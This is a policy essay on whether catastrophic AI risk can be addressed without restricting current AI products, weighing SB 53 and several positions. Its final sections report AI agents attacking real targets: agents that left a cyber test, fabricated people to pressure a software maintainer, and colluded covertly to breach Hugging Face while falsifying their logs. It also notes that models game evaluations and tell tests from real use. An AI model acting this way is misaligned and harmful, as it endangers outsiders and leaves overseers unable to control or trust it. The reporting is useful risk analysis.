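# Can catastrophic AI risks be addressed without restricting today's AI software?

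## The systems and the rules in question

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause harm on the scale of mass death, a collapse of vital systems or a lasting loss of human control. Governments have begun to write rules to address it. California passed the first such law in the United States, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

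Anyone drafting a rule to prevent an AI catastrophe has to decide which systems it covers. Some people who fear catastrophe believe the danger lies in systems nobody has built yet, and conclude that the law can regulate those systems and leave current AI software alone. Current AI software means the models and products already in use when a legislature makes the rule, including copies that people have downloaded to their own machines. A future-only rule applies only to systems more capable than these. Whether one can work depends partly on how developers build and keep changing AI systems, and partly on what different rules require.

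### How developers make and change a model

A general-purpose model can perform many kinds of task, such as writing prose, producing computer code and answering questions about science. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, describes how developers make one. They first collect and clean a very large body of text, images or other data. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of these examples, and an algorithm corrects the model's mistakes by adjusting its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Some laws set a threshold of training compute above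 which a rule applies.

Pre-training produces a base model with broad knowledge. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which for a hospital supplier might be radiological images. They also apply reinforcement learning, rewarding the outputs they want and penalising the others. Much of what a user notices comes from this later training. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI developer Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and harmless assistants.

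A model is only one part of a product. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. Developers may add filters that block harmful requests, or "scaffolding", software that lets a model plan ahead and act on the world. They can use the finished system inside the company, offer it to customers over the internet, or publish the model's weights, making it an "open-weight" model that anyone can download and run. Bengio and colleagues stress that nobody can reverse the release of weights. The owner of a closed model can send a fix to every user at once, but the developer of an open-weight model can't recall the copies or make anyone install an update. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual users but does little to stop a determined user who has kept a copy.

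Developers also keep changing models after release by fine-tuning them again, connecting them to new tools and giving them more computing time per question, which helps most on hard problems that a model can work through in written steps. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger training runs. Developers can also transfer abilities between models by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a stronger model's outputs. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly fine-tuned one model this way for about $10,000, excluding pre-training.

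A model in use on the day a law passes may therefore be able to do much more a year later, even with the same weights. An exemption for existing models needs a test for when a model has changed too much to qualify. SB 53 (unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires a new report when a developer releases "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". It leaves it to the largest developers to explain in their published safety plans how they decide whether a change is substantial.

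### From narrow software to superintelligence

Narrow software does one job. A program that reads mammograms and marks possible tumours cannot draft a letter or break into a computer network. Some narrow programs are still dangerous. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites a drug-discovery system that identified more than 40,000 candidate molecules, including known chemical weapons, when researchers set it to look for poisons. The paper still leaves narrow models out of its proposals. A person who builds a tool to search for toxic compounds intends the harm or can foresee it, so more targeted laws can deal with such cases and liability is easier to assign.

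The general-purpose models now in use range from small ones that run on a laptop to the systems behind the best-known chatbots. A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. Anderljung and colleagues apply the term to models that *could* have abilities that threaten public safety, because many precautions have to start before anyone knows whether a model has them. SB 53 defines it by training compute. Under any of these definitions, a frontier model can be a product already on sale, so a law on frontier models covers such products unless it exempts them.

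Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks, though laws and bills define it differently. One feared route to it is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds a better one. Kaplan writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

Public models in December 2026 are very capable. Anthropic's strongest, Claude Fable 5.2, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes during testing and took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rates the Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to reach that level. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human working time, that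 the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the human in this comparison is more like a new hire or freelancer than someone who knows the project. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Models do less well at work that calls for judgment. METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The laboratories also have stronger models than the ones they sell. Anthropic has disclosed three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and OpenAI has disclosed one from November, according to the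 Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). On Anthropic's own capability index, an internal model scores 186.3 and Fable 5.2 scores 179.4. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026) compares this gap to the step between two recent Anthropic releases, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

### Catastrophic risk and collateral cost

AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. In misuse, a person intends harm and an AI system makes it easier, for example by helping a novice produce a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as scenarios in which one or more general-purpose systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. This could happen without anyone intending harm. The system would need the ability to undermine human control and a tendency to use that ability, and people would have to deploy it where it had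 the opportunity. Experts disagree widely about the odds. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

SB 53 covers both routes, and its bar is far lower than mass death. Under the definition in AGORA's copy, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type:

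- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

Whether a rule targets misuse or loss of control affects where it has to apply. Outsiders cannot misuse a model they cannot reach, so limiting access, or the requests a product will fulfil, reduces the risk of misuse. But a laboratory can lose control of a model that has no customers, so a rule that takes effect only at public release would not prevent an accident with a powerful system used only for internal research.

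A collateral cost is a loss that a rule imposes on systems, people or uses that are not the source of the danger it targets. Anthropic's latest release is an example, although the rule there is the company's own. Anthropic sells one underlying model as two products. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, and is open to everyone. Claude Mythos 5.2 is for organisations doing beneficial work in those fields, which have to apply for access through a verification programme. A biomedical laboratory that has no intention of building a weapon must spend time applying and might be refused. If a law required every developer to keep such safeguards, honest researchers everywhere would face the same burden.

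### Where a rule applies and what form it takes

Legislators can regulate a system at several points in its life, starting with training. SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, would have required operators of large computing clusters to check who their customers were and to keep the ability to shut down any resources being used to train an advanced model, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. A rule at this point can prevent a dangerous model from being created, but it has to work before anyone can test the model.

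The next point at which a rule can apply is internal use. SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models, normally every three months. Release is the most familiar point for a rule because outsiders first get access then. SB 53 calls this deployment and defines it broadly, as letting outsiders use, alter or copy a model, or build it into their own programs. The definition includes publishing a model's weights. Since a developer cannot recall published weights, a rule on publication has to take effect beforehand.

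Rules on use apply to a finished system in a particular setting, such as policing or running critical infrastructure. Many existing and proposed AI rules are of this type. Anderljung and colleagues consider them valuable but insufficient for frontier models, because they think dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly during development or after release, developers struggle to keep a deployed model from causing harm, and models spread quickly. They therefore propose duties during development, at deployment and afterwards.

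At any of these points a rule can take one of several forms, which differ in how far they limit the system itself.

| Form | What it requires | Effect on the system |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Nobody may build, release or use it | Stops it outright |
| Licence | The developer must obtain permission first | Stops it until an authority agrees |
| Testing | The developer, or an outside expert, must look for dangerous abilities | Stops it only if a bad result blocks the next step |
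| Disclosure | The developer must publish or report facts about it | Leaves its permitted uses unchanged |
| Liability | The developer must pay for harm that it causes | Sets no direct limit, but may lead the developer to add some |

### Burdening a product and restricting it

A rule burdens a product if it makes the product more expensive or slower to offer. A rule restricts a product if it limits who may build it, who may have it or what it may do. Every restriction is also a burden, but many rules, most clearly disclosure duties, burden a product without restricting it.

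Under SB 53, a developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a report that includes the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. This work takes staff time, and the law enforces it with civil penalties. However, the developer can publish the report at the same time as the model, and no official has to approve either. A developer could report a serious risk and release the model that day without breaching the reporting duty. The California State Assembly's committee analysis called the bill "very light-touch", and an analysis of an earlier draft noted that it did not "prescribe any particular standards" for developers' safety plans. California State Assembly staff described the duty as explaining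 how, and whether, a company manages catastrophic risk.

The distinction is less clear than this suggests, because SB 53 also requires the largest developers to follow the safety plans they publish. If a company's plan commits it to holding back any model that crosses a stated danger level, the state can enforce that restriction. How much this requirement restricts a company therefore depends on what the company promises in its plan.

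SB 53 also covers models already on the market. Developers must publish a report only for new or substantially modified models, but they must report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, for all their frontier models. People who want no new legal duties on existing products therefore have grounds to object to the law, while those who only want the products to stay available with the same abilities have much less reason to.

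## The argument for leaving today's AI alone

The case for a future-only rule has four premises:

1. A catastrophe would come from systems more capable than those in use.
2. The law can tell those systems apart from current ones.
3. Acting on the more capable systems is enough to prevent a catastrophe, and governments can do it in time.
4. Leaving current AI software alone avoids large costs without causing equally large ones elsewhere.

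Premises 1 to 3 together imply that a future-only rule would work. Premise 4 is the reason to prefer it to a broader rule that might also work.

Premise 4 is hardest to defend for people who oppose any new legal duties on current products, because they have to show that the burden of even a light reporting rule outweighs its benefits.

### What fails without each premise

A rule that covers only future systems would exempt an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded, even if that model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. How likely current systems are to cause a catastrophe depends on how large a catastrophe the law aims to prevent. SB 53 counts some incidents that kill or seriously injure just over 50 people as catastrophic. A model could contribute to an attack of that size long before any model could cause human extinction, so someone can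 reasonably believe that only future systems threaten extinction and still think current ones could cause a smaller disaster.

If the danger lies in future systems but legislators cannot define those systems in terms a court can apply, the law will set its threshold too low and restrict products that people already use, or too high and leave dangerous systems unregulated. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, met this problem in March 2023, days after it published an open letter calling for a pause on training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model. Critics objected that nobody knew what the phrase meant. The institute replied in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for a model's power. Developers now get much of their improvement from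 later training and from extra computation when the model is used, so the proxy is weaker than it was.

The argument assumes that acting on future systems is enough and that it can happen in time, and either assumption could be wrong on its own. Rules on future systems may not be enough if current systems help build the future ones. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had advanced drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. A rule that lets current models do this work restricts only the systems they help build. Adequate rules could also come too late. Amodei described an incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to. The damage was minimal, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take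 over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. If he is right, a legislature that needs two years to pass a law would act too late.

If the premise about costs is false, a rule covering only future systems might still prevent a catastrophe, but nobody would have a reason to choose it over a broader one. The premise is false if a useful rule on current products would cost very little, as a short disclosure duty might, or if exempting those products leaves people exposed to serious harm from them. The Future of Life Institute listed discrimination, misinformation and weaponisation among the harms that AI systems "of any capacity" create, and said it had supported both a pause and laws against such harms.

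### Four versions of the argument

People who want to leave current software alone disagree about what governments should do now about its successors. Their proposals fall into four versions.

| Version | What governments do now | What happens to current software | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for proof | Gather evidence, and regulate when it shows a danger | No new limits | The law may come too late |
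| Set thresholds | Pass rules that apply above a level of compute or capability | Exempt if it falls below the line | The line may be in the wrong place |
| Ban successors | Prohibit the building of more capable systems | Stays in use but improves slowly | Enforcement may reach current uses |
| Fund research and monitoring only | Pay for safety research, measurement and defences | No new limits | A developer can still build a dangerous system |

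### Waiting for proof

In *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, the legal scholar Frazier (2026) argues that regulators should intervene only against "proven, empirical risks at the frontier". He separates "Powerful AI", meaning systems smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most fields, from "Boring AI", which is everything else, and wants developers to be free to build most Boring AI without permission. He also asks for sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless legislators renew it.

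Frazier's evidence of premature regulation includes proposals in Utah and Washington to make AI companion services remind users, sometimes every hour, that they are using AI. He doubts that the reminders work and suspects that users would learn to ignore them. He may well be right, but his example supports caution about consumer rules more than it supports waiting on catastrophic risk, because a legislature can repeal a useless notice but can't undo a catastrophe that happened while it waited for data. Frazier also doesn't say what would count as proof. An incident like the one Amodei described, with real attacks and little damage, could satisfy one legislator but not another.

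Frazier was responding to Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which took a milder position. Amodei recommended limited rules at first, and stronger ones if evidence of danger emerged. He supported SB 53 and a similar New York law, the RAISE Act, because they require frontier developers to disclose information that would help show how serious the risks are. He wrote that Anthropic had helped craft these laws with "a particular focus on trying to minimize collateral damage".

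Amodei illustrated that phrase with an exemption for smaller companies that are unlikely to produce frontier models. He was not asking to exempt the frontier models already on sale, which SB 53 covers. More generally, he advised that regulation should impose "the least burden necessary to get the job done", because rules can destroy economic value, often backfire, and bind people who doubt the risks and might turn out to be right. Frazier adds that startups dispute whether exemptions based on revenue spare them the cost of compliance.

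In January, Amodei thought that much stronger action would need stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. By September he wanted the whole industry to slow down, citing the swarm incident and the faster pace of AI research. Congress had not prepared in the meantime. On 30 November, Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that AI legislation in the United States had largely stalled. Amodei's change of mind suggests that legislators who wait for persuasive evidence may have only months to act on it, though it doesn't prove that the danger is real.

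### Setting thresholds now

In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed letting companies and open-source projects develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. An international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency would oversee any project above a certain level of capability, or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict deployment.

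They gave two reasons for the exemption. The risks of existing systems seemed to them "commensurate with other Internet technologies", and they feared that applying similar standards to much weaker technology would draw attention away from superintelligence. They didn't ask for a complete exemption from law, since they wrote that "we must mitigate the risks of today's AI technology too". They also didn't say where the threshold should be.

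That omission matters because "today's AI" keeps changing. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI made a similar request for "minimal additional regulatory burdens" on most developers, open-source models and almost all uses of the technology available at the time. By then, according to the same text, AI systems could beat the smartest humans in some of the hardest intellectual competitions, and seemed closer to 80% than 20% of the way to being an AI researcher. The 2025 request therefore covered far more capable systems than the 2023 one. OpenAI has since rated its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity. If governments renewed the exemption for "today's AI" every year, no system would ever reach the threshold for regulation, so the threshold has to stay fixed unless legislators give reasons for moving it.

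Amodei moved to a version of this position in November 2026. He still called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), but he outlined a law with much stronger powers than SB 53. As Stanton reports, companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outside testers would examine frontier models for dangers in biology and cybersecurity and for loss of control. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use. Small developers far from the frontier would be exempt from these duties.

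The outline also partly addresses the problem of current AI helping to build dangerous AI. Amodei suggests a waiting period before developers may use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait. But a waiting period doesn't restrict models that have already completed it, so developers could keep using those for AI research.

### Banning successors and keeping existing models

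Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares believe that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like modern methods, everyone will die. They want a ban on advanced AI research and development, but they write in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that "ChatGPT wouldn't have to go away". Self-driving cars could stay too, and they favour exceptions for medical AI that has adequate oversight and avoids "dangerous generality". Under the ban, the public would mainly notice that ChatGPT changed less often. People would also go without the benefits of systems somewhat smarter than today's. Yudkowsky and Soares admit this loss but consider it small because few people are asking for those systems.

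Their promise about ChatGPT depends on governments making sure that nobody is using AI chips to develop more capable AI. The same kinds of chip can train a new model or run an old one, so a government that couldn't distinguish these uses might have to limit both. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the better inspectors could verify how chips were being used, the more activities could continue. They also suggest kill switches in AI chips and emergency shutdown procedures for large data centres. Those measures would burden companies that only run existing models, even if no products were restricted.

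*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, proposed a temporary ban of this kind. It called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but said this "does not mean a pause on AI development in general". In its answers to critics, the institute said that people could keep using systems already on the market and that the pause would affect only a very small number of developers. The letter asked those developers to use the time to make existing systems safer, more accurate and more transparent, while society enjoyed a long "AI summer". It also called for auditing, watermarks on AI-generated content and liability for harm caused by AI. It did not confine these demands to future systems, so current products would have stayed on sale but with new legal duties.

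The institute organised a second appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported on 22 October 2025. Its signatories want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The demand makes no promise about existing products. The closest the statement comes is a line in its introduction saying that "innovative AI tools" could bring great health and prosperity.

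The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), goes a little further and endorses "controllable AI tools" for specific problems in fields such as health, energy and education. It's unclear whether a general-purpose chatbot is a tool in this sense. The introduction defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", while the announcement requires only that it outperform all humans at "most cognitive tasks". Developers could meet the second definition well before the first, so a law that used the second would leave less room between current models and banned ones. The AI researcher Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, denied that it was a ban "in the usual sense" and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures. On that reading,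 the statement is close to a threshold with very strict conditions.

Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, would restrict systems based on what they can do, regardless of when they were built. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) says the danger comes from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is superhuman but narrow, so it is a tool. He would allow many such tools but "close the gates" to systems that match or exceed the best humans on all three properties. Governments would cap the computation that anyone could use to train or run AI. Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if they were not at fault.

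Aguirre's position allows a lot of AI but still restricts some of it. In the "Engineering the future" chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he expects that systems with two of the three properties will take major effort to manage. He wants strong limits on the public release of powerful models, because users who have a model's weights can strip its safeguards. He also accepts that cures for some diseases would take longer to arrive, and calls this "a real cost".

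Some AI models already on sale might fail Aguirre's test. In March 2025 he described current systems as narrow, limited in scope, or in need of constant human oversight. By December 2026 the public could use Claude Fable 5.2, a general-purpose model that had worked for 30 hours on a single proof. It is hard to describe that model as narrow or constantly supervised.

### Funding research and monitoring only

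A government could also leave all AI systems unrestricted and fund work to understand the risks and defend against them. This version needs no legal line between present and future systems, because it restricts neither. It relies more than the others on the claim that the chosen action, in this case spending, is enough. Research prevents a catastrophe only if it produces a defence that works whatever developers do, or if developers voluntarily act on the findings.

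Most of the specific measures OpenAI recommended in 2025 are of this type. It proposed that leading laboratories agree on shared safety principles and tell one another about new risks. It wanted companies and governments to keep measuring the effects of AI. It also called for a "resilience ecosystem" modelled on cybersecurity, where encryption, technical standards, monitoring and emergency response teams have reduced the dangers of the internet to a level society can accept.

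OpenAI didn't claim that this would suffice in every case. It distinguished two schools of thought. One regards AI as a "normal technology", to which society can adapt with conventional policy, and OpenAI thought this view roughly fitted the AI of the time. The other expects superintelligence to arrive in ways and at a speed that humanity has never seen. In that case, OpenAI wrote, ordinary regulation probably couldn't do much, and developers would need to work closely with the governments of several countries on problems such as bioterrorism and self-improving AI. These recommendations kept the exemption for current technology but dropped the 2023 licensing threshold, and OpenAI no longer said what rule would apply to later systems.

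Stanton reports that Amodei objects to relying on voluntary action because a single company that defects can put the public at risk even if all the others behave safely. This objection is strong against shared safety principles, which a company can ignore at will, but weaker against defences that protect people from every developer's models, such as more secure software. Aguirre also wants large public research programmes, including one to prove mathematically that an AI system's off-switch works, but he wants them in addition to limits on computation.

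### Why opponents share the premises

Frazier, OpenAI, and Yudkowsky and Soares disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and how much power governments should have over AI. They also exempt current software for different reasons. OpenAI considers it a normal technology. Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence would kill everyone, so they consider a chatbot's risks minor by comparison. They also share some of Frazier's dislike of regulation. They think the US Food and Drug Administration kills far more people by delaying medicines than it saves by blocking dangerous ones, and that burdensome rules essentially destroyed the American nuclear power industry.

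Exempting existing products also makes it easier to find allies. Yudkowsky and Soares note that most people don't keep dozens of top-end AI chips in their garages or run huge data centres, so few would feel the effects of a ban on new development. Signatories of the 2025 statement included Steve Bannon, a right-wing media figure, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, along with evangelical leaders, Prince Harry and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

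Some of these people would probably disagree about a law on current chatbots. In the statements Hardin collected, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore wanted developers to build powerful tools quickly to help cure diseases, while the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that would "groom our kids" and make money from advertisements. Both could sign because the statement concerned only superintelligence. A poll the institute published at the same time found that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and that 73% supported robust regulation of AI. Many people who oppose superintelligence therefore do not want governments to leave the rest of AI alone.

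AI companies also have a commercial motive, because an exemption would protect the products they already sell. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) raises a similar concern about Amodei's September plan to slow the frontier, which Altman and Elon Musk both welcomed. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and doubts that the industry should police itself. Because companies pay for regulation while other people suffer many of the harms it might prevent, the companies' interest in the argument is a good reason to examine its premise about costs closely, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

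Two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, also reached agreement from different starting points. Their negotiations produced the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, a bill on frontier AI safety. According to LawAI, a legal research organisation, Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat to support a bill that would override state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the announcement of the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to support the bill. Anthropic had already built that model, so her reason for regulating the frontier is hard to reconcile with the premise that only future systems are dangerous.

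## Whether the danger lies only in systems not yet built

Premise 1 is that a catastrophe would come from systems more capable than those in use. Its supporters often make the stronger claim that it would come from systems nobody has built yet. The two claims differ because laboratories build models months before selling them and keep some for internal research. The evidence also differs between misuse, which depends on who has access to a model, and loss of control, which can happen with a model that has no customers.

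### Biological weapons

Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several AI companies released models with extra safeguards because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice develop a biological weapon. The tests did not establish that the models would help. No company can settle the question by letting untrained people try to make a weapon, so testers have to infer the answer from how a model handles narrower questions and tasks. A model might do well on those without giving a novice enough help to succeed in the laboratory.

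Reassuring test results for current products are also weaker evidence of safety than they once were. Bengio and colleagues write that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected.

The companies' doubt still matters for premise 1. If these models are able to help a novice, the safeguards are what prevent it. The companies added those safeguards by choice, and a law that placed no duties on existing products would leave the companies free to remove them.

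Amodei's own view gives premise 1 some support. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reports that in June 2026, after Anthropic released its Mythos model, he wrote that biological risks and "serious AI autonomy risks" might soon follow. He did not claim that the products then on sale already posed these dangers in full.

### The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

There is more public evidence about cyberattacks. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, on 7 April 2026. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not put it on general sale. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations to find and repair weaknesses in their own software.

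The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave Mythos Preview "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a target system and retrieve hidden data. No model could complete AISI's expert-level exercises before April 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). AISI also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which would take a skilled human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

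AISI called this a step up in a field where models were already improving fast. But ten attempts is a small sample, and the simulated network was deliberately built to be vulnerable. AISI could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems, as Quinn reported for the news site Digit.

In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed all the public evidence. It separated two skills that an attacker needs: finding a flaw in software, and developing an exploit, which is a way of using the flaw to break in. For exploits, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model's score with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Some commentators had judged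 the two models equal, partly because they used scores from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, so the surge may reflect more searching rather than a better model. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

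According to that review, a startup called AISLE claimed that even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to show off Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large body of code, but if AISLE is right, Mythos Preview was less exceptional than Anthropic suggested, and part of its ability is already in models that people have downloaded and that no government can recall.

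OpenAI reached a similar point five months later. On 1 September it said it would soon release Astra broadly but would at first limit the model's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Days earlier, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies had warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) names hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets.

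OpenAI and Anthropic had reasons to exaggerate, since both were preparing to sell shares to the public and calling a model dangerous also makes it sound impressive. The work of AISI and Epoch AI is therefore better evidence than the companies' announcements. It supports the narrower claim that by April 2026 at least one existing model was much better at turning known flaws into working attacks than anything before it.

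People disagree about whether such a model could cause a catastrophe. Fox, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, found opinions ranging from hundreds of billions of dollars in potential damage to the view that the whole affair was overhyped. The higher figure would far exceed SB 53's $1 billion threshold. Epoch AI took a middle position, expecting that wide access to these abilities would force software makers to either fix flaws much faster or face many more successful attacks.

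None of this requires superintelligence. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus thought Mythos was probably not artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person. He called the question a "red herring" and added that "AI doesn’t need to be AGI to cause harm".

### Agents that attacked real targets

Two incidents in July 2026 bear on loss of control. In both, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test went outside it and acted against real people or companies.

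In one of the tests, AISI asked seven models to find protected data in a simulated network, in 122 runs in total. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, took 17 of these actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts them in 9 of the model's 43 runs, or about one in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

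AISI found no resulting harm in the outside world and listed several reasons for caution. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, so the public could not buy the models in that form. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. However, some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

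AISI also could not say to what extent the agents understood that their targets were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by recreating the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. An honest mistake about the setting therefore cannot fully explain the attacks.

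The other, larger incident happened inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were supposed to work separately found ways to communicate, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

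OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. One of its teams noticed some of the forbidden communication and internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant it was. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July. Ajeya Cotra, who took part in an independent investigation, had expected to find a handful of agents, but she writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that about 1,200 had been in contact and about 700 had worked together on the attack. Some had also tried to falsify the records of their actions.

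As in AISI's test, the agents ran without the protections that customers get. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise computer infrastructure in this kind of test. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. OpenAI also concluded that its monitoring system, which was not used in these tests, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Both findings suggest that the products on sale are much safer than the same kind of model in a laboratory. They are a reason to spare ordinary users from restrictions, but not laboratories.

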